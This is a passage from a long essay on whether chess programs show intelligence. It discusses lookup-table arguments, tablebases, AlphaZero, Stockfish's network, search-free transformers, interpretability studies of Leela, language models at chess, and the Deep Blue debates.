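The computer scientist Hector Levesque used this kind of argument against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a book of instructions. Some critics said that the man and the book together might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and still not understand Chinese. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque asks what such a book would be like, using a simpler task in which someone who cannot add has to sum twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that listed every answer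 would need ten billion chapters for the first number, ten billion sections in each chapter for the second, and so on, for a total of 10^200 entries. A book small enough to exist would have to explain a method of adding, and a person who memorized it would have learned to add.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson made the point more generally in his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. A program could pass a conversation test of fixed length by looking up its replies in a table, but the table would grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. For Aaronson, the interesting question is whether an *efficient* program could pass, one whose computing needs grow much more slowly.

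This reply is a good point about evidence. If a table of whole conversations can't fit in the universe, then anything that converses sensibly for an hour must be doing something other than looking them up. The reply is weaker against Block's conclusion, which is about what intelligence is. Block compares his argument to refuting a definition of "life" that would make paper clips alive. One clear counterexample is enough, and it only has to be conceivable. Also, someone who says that a good talker can't be a mere table is using behaviour to infer how the talker works, and on the process view, how it works is what matters.

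For chess endings with seven or fewer pieces, the reply fails even as a point about evidence, because the lookup table exists and fits on a single large hard drive. Perfect play in such an ending is therefore no sign that the player can calculate or understand anything. The reply still holds with all 32 pieces on the board, since nobody could build Shannon's dictionary. So whether a good move is evidence of more than lookup depends on how many pieces are left and how much storage people can buy. That dependence is acceptable in a rule about evidence but would be strange in a definition of intelligence.

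*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later article, objects to Block on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. Block had considered one possible giveaway, that a list written last year contains no sensible answer about this week's news. He replied that a person can be intelligent without following the news. Chess has no such giveaway because its rules stay the same, so a correct entry never goes out of date. Within its range, a tablebase also makes no mistakes that could reveal that it is looking up stored answers.

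The other main reply, which Block makes about his own machine, is that whatever built the table did the thinking. But nobody thought of the moves in a tablebase. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one move that saved the draw, a bishop retreat into the corner. According to Lichess, nobody established this conclusively for about thirty years, and the new eight-piece tables confirm it. Guo, de Man and Bourzutschky showed great skill in making such large computations possible, but they did not need to know how to play the endings.

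That leaves the generating program, which only lists positions and marks them. Either this marking is intelligent, or perfect play in these endings requires no intelligence about chess from anyone or anything. The second is more plausible. It makes the tablebase a better example for the process view than Block's machine, because a defender of the performance view can point to the intelligent programmers who wrote that machine's replies. That defender could still say that a tablebase covers too narrow a range of positions to count as intelligent.

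However, the example also suggests that lookup is the wrong thing to object to. Henry Baker pointed out that a program for exhaustive search is far shorter than a disc full of endings, in reply to Dubuque's conjecture that a huge endgame database might be the shortest description of perfect play. Given time, a short program could reproduce the whole table from the rules. An engine that discarded its tables and repeated the full retrograde analysis before every move would play the same moves, months apart, and would calculate each one. Anyone who denies that the table is intelligent would probably deny it of this engine too, so their objection must be to mechanical enumeration, whether the program does it in advance or during the game. Human masters also play memorized openings and textbook endings, and people do not usually think them less intelligent for it.

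The objection to lookup applies to very little of a modern engine's play. Even if Stockfish deserves no credit for moves it takes from a tablebase, playing without the tables would lower its rating by only a point or two of Elo.

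## Engines that learn, and networks that play without search

When the LessWrong commenter asked in 2009 whether any chess program deserved to be called intelligent, people still wrote the engines' evaluation functions by hand. The strongest engines now use a *neural network* instead, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers ("parameters") that a computer tunes by training on examples. Some networks play at grandmaster level with almost no help from a search program. Objections based on how the 2009 engines worked may not apply to these newer programs.

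### How AlphaZero learns

In December 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. It started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess about what to examine. The other is a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), which estimates the result of the game. AlphaZero uses both in *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds the game tree one position at a time:

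1. From the position on the board, the program follows moves that are already in its tree, always taking the move with the highest score (explained below).
2. When it reaches a position that is not in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it.
3. It passes the network's value back along the path and updates the average value of every move on it.
4. It repeats these steps many times, then plays the move it has tried most often.

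The score in step 1, which Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, set out in full, is

Q + C × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of times the search has tried any move in that position. C changes slowly as the search goes on.

Suppose C is 1 and the search has tried move A 15 times and move B once. A has a probability of 0.6 and an average value of 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 4/16, or 0.25. B has a probability of 0.3 and an average value of 0, so its score is 0.3 × 4/2, or 0.6. The program tries B next, although A has the higher average value so far. If B keeps turning out badly, its bonus shrinks and the search goes back to A. The search may hardly explore a move to which the network gives a very low probability.

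The network learns from this search. AlphaZero starts with random parameters and plays both sides of each game. Training then adjusts the parameters to bring the network's value v closer to the actual result z, and its move probabilities p closer to π, the proportions in which the search tried the moves. Formally, it minimizes

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the last term discourages large parameters θ. The search usually improves on the network's first guess, so the network is learning to guess what its own search would conclude. The next games use the updated network, which gives the search better guesses to start from.

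AlphaZero took four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating games, to overtake the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 engine championship. Once fully trained, AlphaZero played that version 100 times at a minute per move, winning 28 games and drawing 72.

AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. Running a large network on one position takes far more arithmetic than a hand-written evaluation, so AlphaZero did not necessarily do less calculating. But it chose its positions much more selectively, which Silver and colleagues call arguably a more "human-like" approach and trace back to Shannon. Even so, AlphaZero examined nearly five million positions in a minute, compared with a human master's few dozen.

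DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code, so volunteers set out to reproduce the engine. Their version, Leela Chess Zero (Leela), has since become much stronger than the original.

### Stockfish's network

Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and replaced its evaluation function. In 2020, version 12 adopted an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a type of network Yu Nasu invented in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess. Maharaj and colleagues describe the 2021 version as a small four-layer network built to run fast on ordinary processors.

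The network's inputs are yes-or-no facts that each combine the position of a king with that of another piece, such as whether Black has the king on g8 and a certain piece on d8. Most moves change only a few of these facts, so the engine can adjust the first layer's previous result instead of recalculating it from scratch. This makes the network "efficiently updatable". It still took about twice as long to run as the hand-written evaluation, but its more accurate evaluations more than made up for the lost speed.

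The training data came from Stockfish. The network learned to predict the score that the old hand-written evaluation would give after a search of moderate depth. When the engine runs the network at a leaf of its search, it therefore gets an estimate of what a further search from there would have found. Maharaj and colleagues suggest thinking of the network as a multiplier of search depth.

AlphaZero and Stockfish both contain networks that imitate the results of searches. AlphaZero's network got its chess knowledge from the program's own games, whereas Stockfish's first learned to predict an evaluation function that people had written.

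### Plaskett's puzzle

Selective search guided by a good network is not always the better method, despite what AlphaZero's victory suggested. Maharaj and colleagues found an exception when they gave Stockfish 14 and Leela an endgame study that the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created in 1970. The English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White wins by a long series of forcing moves that includes giving up a knight when already behind in material.

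In a corrected version of the puzzle, White can force checkmate in 15 moves. Stockfish searched nearly 1.9 billion positions over 24 minutes on an ordinary processor before it found the mate. It had to reach a nominal depth of 37 plies, although the mate takes only about 30. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to late-move reductions, which would have cut short the lines that begin with the knight sacrifice.

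Leela searched 60 million positions without finding the mate. Its network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4 percent and a tempting capture 15.8 percent. The search then widened the gap, devoting 92.5 percent of its positions to the capture. The winning move is a sacrifice that scores badly until the search reaches the end of the mate, so none of the earlier results directed more of the search toward it.

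Leela had examined far fewer positions than Stockfish, but each one took more computation to evaluate. To compare them fairly, Maharaj and colleagues used the ratio from an engine tournament, where Stockfish had searched about 1,084 positions for every one of Leela's. By that ratio, Leela had received 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish and still failed.

Maharaj and colleagues also tried giving Leela the first move. It then found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million. They count this as a strength of Leela's, and it is one when measured by positions searched, but by their own conversion rate Leela still used about 12 times as much computing power as Stockfish.

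This is only one puzzle, which its composer designed to defeat players' intuitions, and both engines have changed a great deal since 2021. Still, it shows that an engine that concentrates its search on the moves it rates as promising can miss what a broader search finds, as can the grandmasters in Brussels.

### A network without a search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested how well a network that imitates a search plays without one. They used a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models. "Amortized" means that the heavy computation takes place in advance, during training.

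Researchers took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict a player's chances of winning after a given move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the best prediction, without generating any of the opponent's replies.

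The program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. The median grandmaster's rating in such games is 2730, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). The program also found the complete solution to 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it could not have looked up most of the answers.

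The network's rating was only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, that the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The network built by Ruoss and colleagues can have trouble finishing games it is winning. In an overwhelmingly winning position, many moves lead to almost certain victory, so the network scores them all alike. Because it has no memory of its previous moves, it may keep switching between winning plans without completing any of them. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish, a search engine for chess. When the network rated all of its top five moves above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. They also added a check for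 moves that would repeat a position for the third time and so allow a draw, which the network could not detect. The program therefore plays without search for most of a game, but relies on it to finish many won games.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among several engines, with and without their searches:

| System | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
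| Leela | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | none |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | not tested | 2711 |

AlphaZero and Leela have separate outputs for moves and values, and the figures for the network alone come from the value output, which played better. Adding search, at only 400 simulations per move, raised their ratings by more than 400 points. The transformer finished about 400 points behind its teacher, Stockfish, which corresponds to an expected score of roughly 91 percent for Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a larger network would close the gap.

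A later study, *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), trained a Llama model, originally designed for text, to play chess. From games against Stockfish at reduced strengths, the study estimated the model's rating at 2630 and that of Ruoss and colleagues' transformer at 2682. The original result therefore does not depend on one network design.

### Signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network

A program without a search routine can still look ahead if training has produced something like a search inside its network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's network with the tree search switched off. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, so they could examine what information it stored at each square.

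The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved but a weaker network did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead. They focused on the third ply of each solution, which is the player's second move. If the network looks ahead, the square where that move lands should affect its choice of first move.

In their first experiment, they altered the position slightly so that the best move changed, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. When they did this in a middle layer for the square of the third ply, the network's confidence in the right move dropped by an average equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 percent. The most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect, measured in log odds.

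In their second experiment, the researchers found a component that often carries information from the square of the third ply to the square of the first. They set one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the network's confidence by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 18 percent. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

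Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple program that predicts a piece of information from a network's activations. It predicted the third ply correctly in 92 percent of the puzzles. The same kind of probe was correct in only 15 percent when trained on a network with random parameters, so the probe was not computing the answer by itself.

The interventions are stronger evidence than the probing, because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, whereas changing the activations changed the move. Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that they had selected difficult tactical positions, had followed only one line of play in each, and could not describe the procedure that the network carries out. They did not claim to have found a search, which would compare several lines.

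*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it were weighing both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh plies. The seventh was faint and seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, whereas Stockfish routinely searches beyond 20 plies.

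Cruz's results also narrow the original finding, because the effects varied greatly with the kind of position. The component that carries information back from the third ply was important mainly when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, as it did in most of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues selected. In some other kinds of puzzle, disturbing any single component of this type had little effect. The network seems to use a collection of partly specialized mechanisms rather than one general procedure like minimax.

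A more serious limit comes from Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They worked out which move the same network would play if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle or late layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate, and in about half of those the mate was two moves away.

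The network still looked ahead in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them and got similar but somewhat weaker results, with the probe reading the third ply correctly in up to 79 percent of cases. Most of the right moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way.

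Although the late layers lose some solutions, their caution helps the network in ordinary games. Stopping one layer early would lower its rating from 2268 to 1670. When Sandmann and colleagues turned the tree search back on and gave it enough time, the engine recovered the lost solutions. Their results do not contradict Jenner and colleagues' evidence of look-ahead, but show that the network can look ahead correctly and still play a different move.

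### General language models

Language models such as GPT and Gemini learn mainly from text and are not built specifically for chess. At the end of 2025, most were still poor players. *LLM CHESS* (2025) compared a range of models with the average chess.com user, rated 611, and only OpenAI's o3 did better.

Language models have improved quickly at chess. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues reported Lichess-scale ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on 32 games each. These ratings are far above an ordinary player's and around 500 to 650 points below the median grandmaster's. Google and OpenAI already have newer models.

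An engine's programmers build in the rules, so it never considers an illegal move, but a language model has to keep track of the board itself and sometimes tries one. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from around the start of 2026 play each other, and told them only that a move was illegal, not why. Gemini 3 Pro, the winner, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while the weakest models needed more than five and often more than ten. A common error was to leave the king in check. In games with many illegal moves, only 10 to 20 percent of them came in the first half. The researchers attribute this partly to memorized openings, so a weak model may in effect have an opening book and little to use after it runs out.

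Being good at chess did not make a model good at other games. Gemini 3 Pro came eighth out of ten at poker in the same study.

Bhaskar and colleagues also built a specialist, Queen, by connecting Leela's network to a small language model. Queen has a rating of 2697 and explains its moves in words. It improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's. Queen wrote analyses of the positions after its three most promising moves, a second language model combined them into one explanation, and Queen trained on the result. Its chess ability depended heavily on Leela's network. Before this loop began, the model had a rating of 1782 with the network and 514 when it was given a written description of the board instead.

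Queen's explanations are weaker than its moves. They scored 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess ideas, compared with 3.61 for those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is rated more than 600 points lower as a player. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so the exact gap is not very reliable, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen sometimes describes ideas that are not there. People often ask players to explain a move to find out how they chose it, but a fluent explanation from a model like Queen is poor evidence of how it chose the move.

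### If searching disqualifies an engine

If search is the only reason to deny that Stockfish is intelligent, then Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, which hardly ever uses a search program, may be intelligent even though Stockfish is not. That would be odd, because the transformer learned to play entirely from the results of Stockfish's searches and is a weaker imitation of it.

The transformer differs from Block's Jones, who could echo the two grandmasters only while one sat at the other board. It plays without Stockfish's help, in positions that Stockfish never scored for it, so it is neither relaying moves nor replaying stored answers. The objection that it only echoes Stockfish would also apply to people who learn from engines, and we do not usually credit the engine with the moves they later find.

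Another reply is that the network's arithmetic is just as mechanical as a search. That is true, but an objection to mechanical processes applies to every program, not just those that search, and the objector would have to explain why the physical processes in a brain are different.

The objector's most natural reply is to accept the result and say that the network recognizes good moves, much as Shannon said masters recognize familiar situations, whereas Stockfish finds them by brute force. But Leela's network, which can choose a move alone, chooses better moves when a search tests its choices. If the network alone were intelligent, it would be strange if adding search made the complete engine unintelligent. Human players also calculate to test their intuitions. Searching therefore cannot disqualify an engine. The more defensible claim is that search is not enough for intelligence, and that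 something else has to guide it or evaluate what it finds.

That claim no longer separates Stockfish cleanly from the rest, because Stockfish also uses a network to evaluate positions, one trained on the results of searches. The claim also leaves open whether to look for the missing ingredient in the finished player or in the process that produced it. Block said that a machine with general means of learning would have an intelligence of its own. AlphaZero's training program is a fairly general learner, which mastered shogi and Go as well as chess, but the network it produces does not learn while playing.

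The work on Leela's network shows that the process view can be hard to apply in practice. In 2009, a commenter who knew in general how programmers wrote engines could describe how an engine chose its moves. Nobody wrote the procedure inside Leela's network, and three studies have so far recovered only parts of it. The process view can still be right when the process is hard to discover, but its supporters then have to withhold judgement on many of the systems they most want to judge.

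## Arguments over calling Deep Blue's search intelligent

Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov made the question of whether searching is thinking front-page news. Philosophers, computer scientists and chess players answered it in newspapers and on television, and many of their arguments reappear in the 2009 thread.

### The two matches

Kasparov won the first match against Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, but Kasparov won three of the next five and drew the other two. Before the New York rematch in May 1997, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report on the match.

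Kasparov won the first game of the rematch. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) recounts how the second unsettled him. He offered a pawn, expecting Deep Blue to take it as chess programs usually did, but it continued its own attack. Kasparov resigned, and the next day people following the match online showed that he could have drawn. His adviser Frederic Friedel explained on the American television programme The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that Kasparov had assumed a computer playing so well would have calculated everything. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, Kasparov made a mistake in the opening and resigned after 19 moves. *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) gives the final score as 3½–2½.

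Kasparov hinted that a person had helped Deep Blue in the second game, and demanded its logs. IBM handed them over only after the match. Hoekenga found no real evidence of cheating.

Few of the people arguing about Deep Blue's intelligence disputed its strength at chess, although six games are weak evidence of which player was stronger, and Kasparov resigned one of them in a drawn position.

### Those who said it was thinking

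The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In a February 1996 New York Times article, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, Simon said that human thought consists of a great capacity for recognition and an ability to search selectively, and that a computer thinks to some degree if it has a sense of where to look. Deep Blue discarded useless lines instead of following every one, so Simon was willing to call what it did thinking.

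After the rematch, Simon and Munakata argued that chess knowledge accounted for most of Deep Blue's improvement. Its speed had doubled since 1996, but they estimated that each extra ply multiplied the work by four or five, so the added speed deepened the search by only about half a ply. Grandmasters had also noticed a change in the quality of its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of positions.

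Simon's comparison with human thought slightly overstates the similarity. Deep Blue skipped lines mostly because alpha-beta had proved them irrelevant, whereas a master skips moves because they look wrong. The machine's extensions of forcing lines fit Simon's description better.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, gave more qualified support. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he mainly argued against the claim that Deep Blue had no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He wrote that the machine was not really intelligent, because it could not recognize a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won, but by the end of the essay he had settled on "a little bit" intelligent.

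McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, so the right idea "just occurs" to them and we call it insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, we could watch it check all 10,000 and would call the process blind. This is a good reply to the objection that the individual steps are mindless, but it does not address the objection that the steps have to be organized in a particular way and that going through millions of positions is the wrong way.

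The philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that Kasparov's way of choosing moves was very different from Deep Blue's. In "Higher Games" (*MIT Technology Review*, 2007), he described Kasparov's brain as a massively parallel search engine with excellent methods of pruning. He argued that calling Kasparov's method "intuition" only means that Kasparov did not know how his good moves came to him.

Dennett claimed too much when he wrote that it is "simply not so" that the two methods were entirely unlike. He also wrote that nobody knows how Kasparov's brain works, which leaves room for a large difference. Hoekenga describes some evidence of one, a study by the psychologist Neil Charness, who followed a Canadian player for nine years as he rose from weak amateur to leading master. At the end the player knew much more about chess but analysed positions no more extensively than at the start. Dennett could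 answer that such studies capture only conscious analysis, and McDermott made the same point about people's confidence that grandmasters do not examine millions of positions. But that is a reason to suspend judgement about unconscious search rather than assume it happens.

### Those who said it was not

Some critics would have denied that any computer program was intelligent, however it chose its moves. The philosopher John Searle told the New York Times that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move. Searle said that because both players see the whole board, every position has an optimal move, and a machine that finds that move better than we do matters no more than a pocket calculator. In a 1999 exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, Searle added that once we know a computer works by shuffling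 symbols, its behaviour is no evidence that it is conscious.

The computer scientist David Gelernter also compared Deep Blue to a calculator. In *How Hard Is Chess*, he wrote that people need their minds to do arithmetic, but that we conclude from calculators that it can be done without one. He thought the same was true of chess. The analogy alone does not establish this, because everyone agrees that calculators have no minds, while whether Deep Blue had one was disputed. Gelernter's separate reason for denying that it had a mind was that it wanted nothing, feared nothing and cared about nothing.

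If Searle and Gelernter are right, it doesn't matter that Deep Blue used brute force. A program that examined only 44 positions and recognized familiar patterns as a master does would be no more conscious than Deep Blue and would care no more about winning. Their objection also doesn't apply to people like McDermott, who use "intelligent" to describe an ability and treat consciousness as a separate question.

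Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected to the method. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times. "Now, I realize it doesn't." Hofstadter still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said that a player can bypass deep thinking, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings.

McDermott used the same analogy to argue the opposite. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter uses flying to stand for playing chess and flapping for thinking, while McDermott uses flying to stand for thinking and flapping for the way humans think. The analogy can illustrate either view, but it isn't evidence for either, because choosing what flying stands for already assumes an answer.

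The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, debated Dennett on The NewsHour the day after the rematch. He argued that chess is completely cut off from the rest of life, and that a fast enough machine will win because the game's possibilities can in principle be listed. Everyday life has no such list, he said, and people cope with it through their bodies and their sense of what is relevant. He was willing to agree with Dennett that performance is what counts, provided it was performance in the everyday world.

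Dreyfus's view here is close to that of McDermott, who also thought the machine far too narrow. Dennett, too, called chess programming an offshoot of the most interesting work in AI, "largely for the reasons" Dreyfus gave. All three could have agreed that Deep Blue played superb chess and could do nothing else. They disagreed about whether that deserves a little credit or none.

Kasparov's view varied. Friedel reported in 1997 that performance was what mattered to Kasparov, and that it made no sense to admire a game and then withdraw the praise on learning that a computer had played it. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, though losing to a $10 million alarm clock made him feel no better.

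### McCarthy's fruit flies

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was more interested in what Deep Blue's builders had learned than in whether it should be called intelligent. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a review published a month after the rematch, he recalled the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is the *Drosophila* of AI. Geneticists study these fruit flies because they breed quickly and take up little room. McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

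He listed three abilities of human players that harder problems than chess would demand:

- People consider only promising moves. Early programs did too, until programmers turned to less selective searches.
- People reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position. An early Soviet program could do this, but its successors rejected the same moves millions of times over.
- People divide the board into regions, analyse each separately and then consider how they interact. On a board 32 squares wide, McCarthy thought, people would play almost as well as usual, while the programs of 1997 could not search deeply.

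McCarthy took the amount of computing Deep Blue needed as a measure of how little anyone understood about intelligence, and proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation. Kasparov similarly complained in his 2010 essay that because brute-force programs played the best chess, nobody bothered to build one that thought like a person.

Part of this proved correct, as programmers did return to risky pruning and it made engines far stronger. But McCarthy also wrote that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary" for Go, which has too many moves for exhaustive search. AlphaZero mastered Go without anyone programming it to divide the board. It may have learned to do something similar, but even then its designers did not have to understand the ability McCarthy wanted them to study.

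### Intelligence as selective search

More than twenty years before the rematch, Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell had set out a theory of how search relates to intelligence. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, they proposed that people and computers solve problems by *heuristic search*, which means using rules of thumb ("heuristics") to guide a process of generating possible solutions, changing them step by step, and testing them until one works (Newell and Simon, 1976).

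They explained the idea with simple algebra. A program could solve 7x + 3 = 4x + 18 by trying one number after another until both sides matched, but nobody would call that intelligent. It could instead compare the equation with the form of a solution, "x = something", and remove whatever does not belong. Subtracting 4x from both sides leaves 3x + 3 = 18, subtracting 3 leaves 3x = 15, and dividing by 3 gives x = 5. They still count this as a search, but it never branches, because every step uses information about the problem.

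Newell and Simon concluded that search is fundamental to intelligence but that the amount of search does not measure it. In their view, a problem is hard because solving it without intelligence would take a great deal of search. They described the task of intelligence as averting the "exponential explosion" of possibilities, and said that for a system with limited resources, intelligence means making wise choices about what to do next.

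Intelligence can improve a search only if the possibilities have some pattern. If someone has set a combination lock at random, a genius has no better way of opening it than anyone else. Newell and Simon said that in such cases no system can show more intelligence than any other.

Newell and Simon ranked pruning fairly low. They counted alpha-beta among the "weak methods", which control exponential growth but do not prevent it. Even when alpha-beta halves the exponent, the search still grows exponentially with depth. Considering only plausible moves also reduces the branching without ending it. To do better, a system needs knowledge, and they estimated that a chess master recognizes something like 50,000 patterns.

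On this theory, Deep Blue is intelligent to some degree. If every position had 35 legal moves, an unpruned search 12 plies deep would examine about 3.4 × 10^18 positions. Deep Blue searched to about that depth by examining some 23 billion, or about one in every 150 million of those positions. A master who finds an equally good move after considering a few dozen positions has avoided far more of the search, and so shows more intelligence.

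The theory also resolves a puzzle that a reader put to the website AskPhilosophers. A computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess by working through every possible game, which seems an exceedingly dumb method, so the reader asked whether imperfect play shows more intelligence than perfect play. In their replies, Heck and Rapaport (2014) declined to call a perfect chess program intelligent, Heck because it would simply make the best move at each stage and Rapaport because it could do nothing else. Newell and Simon had explicitly set aside machines that can search an exponentially growing tree without slowing down. Such a machine never has to choose what to examine, so it does not need intelligence in their sense, whereas an imperfect player with limited time does.

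Tablebases are a harder case for Newell and Simon's theory. An engine that looks up a seven-piece ending does no search, so if we count only the search done during play, it rates above any master. Newell and Simon could reply that they defined intelligence as the ability to *extract* information about a problem as well as use it, and that the program that built the table extracted this information by the least selective method possible.

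They doubted that brute force would ever produce good chess, and called the poor results up to then an important empirical finding. Simon admitted in 1996 that he had not foreseen that computers would reach human level through brute force rather than selectivity. But that error was about how much intelligence a machine needs to play strong chess. It doesn't affect their account of what intelligence is, which allows a machine to make up for a lack of intelligence with faster hardware.

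### The factoring program

A 2009 commenter compared chess to factoring, arguing that if brute-force search with a few optimizations is intelligent, then a factoring program is too. Another commenter in the thread gave 9,991 as an example of a number to factor.

The simplest factoring program uses *trial division*. It divides the number by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each following prime until one leaves no remainder. It can stop at the square root, because two factors both larger than the square root would multiply to more than the number. The square root of 9,991 is just under 100, and there are 25 primes below 100. The program tries all 25 and succeeds on the last, 97, because 9,991 = 97 × 103.

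Trial division becomes hopeless as numbers grow, because every two additional digits multiply the work by about ten. If a 300-digit number is the product of two 150-digit primes, the program may have to try around 3 × 10^147 primes. At a trillion trillion divisions per second, this would take about 10^116 years.

The "few optimizations" in this program resemble those in a chess engine. For a number with k digits, stopping at the square root cuts the range to search from about 10^k to 10^(k/2). In the best case, alpha-beta pruning also halves the exponent in the number of positions to search, and neither shortcut can make the search miss the answer. If an engine used only shortcuts like these, the commenter's comparison would be fair.

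A quicker way to factor 9,991 is to notice that it is 9 less than 10,000, so it equals 100² − 3², which is (100 − 3) × (100 + 3). Most people would probably consider someone who spotted this intelligent, and Newell and Simon could explain why, since noticing the pattern replaces 25 divisions with one step. The best-known methods for factoring large numbers extend this idea, using a good deal of number theory to find two squares whose difference is a *multiple* of the number.

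The commenter was right that some problems can be solved by brute force and therefore do not require intelligence. But brute force alone can factor only small numbers, and it can solve chess positions only when few pieces are left, as in the tablebases. With a full board, an engine also needs an evaluation function, and today's engines add pruning, which can mistakenly discard good moves.

The commenter could improve the argument by replacing trial division with an advanced factoring method. Such methods are nothing like brute force, yet hardly anyone would call a program that runs them intelligent. This is a problem for anyone who thinks selectivity alone makes a search intelligent. One answer is that the intelligence belongs to the mathematicians who discovered the methods, but then much of Deep Blue's intelligence belongs to the people who wrote its evaluation function. The other, following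 McDermott, is that the factoring program is a little bit intelligent. This sounds absurd if "intelligent" means having thought or reason, but much less so if intelligence comes in degrees, including tiny ones.

### Moving the goalposts

Another commenter in the thread complained that once a computer reliably outperforms people at a task, we stop counting the task as a sign of true intelligence. DeRose (1997) had made a similar complaint on a mailing list two days after the rematch, writing in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* that every time AI succeeds in some special domain, the domain becomes "no longer AI".

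The commenter's evidence was poor. He claimed that 150 years earlier, people would have considered factoring large numbers the pinnacle of intelligence. When challenged for a reference, he instead made the much weaker claim that a person in the street would still be impressed by someone who could factor 9,991.

Chess is a better example because many people did treat it as a test of intelligence. A test can either define intelligence or provide evidence of it. Someone who defines intelligence as playing great chess, then drops that definition when a machine does it, has changed the standard. But a person might instead have predicted that great chess would come with other abilities, as it does in people, and can learn that the prediction was false.

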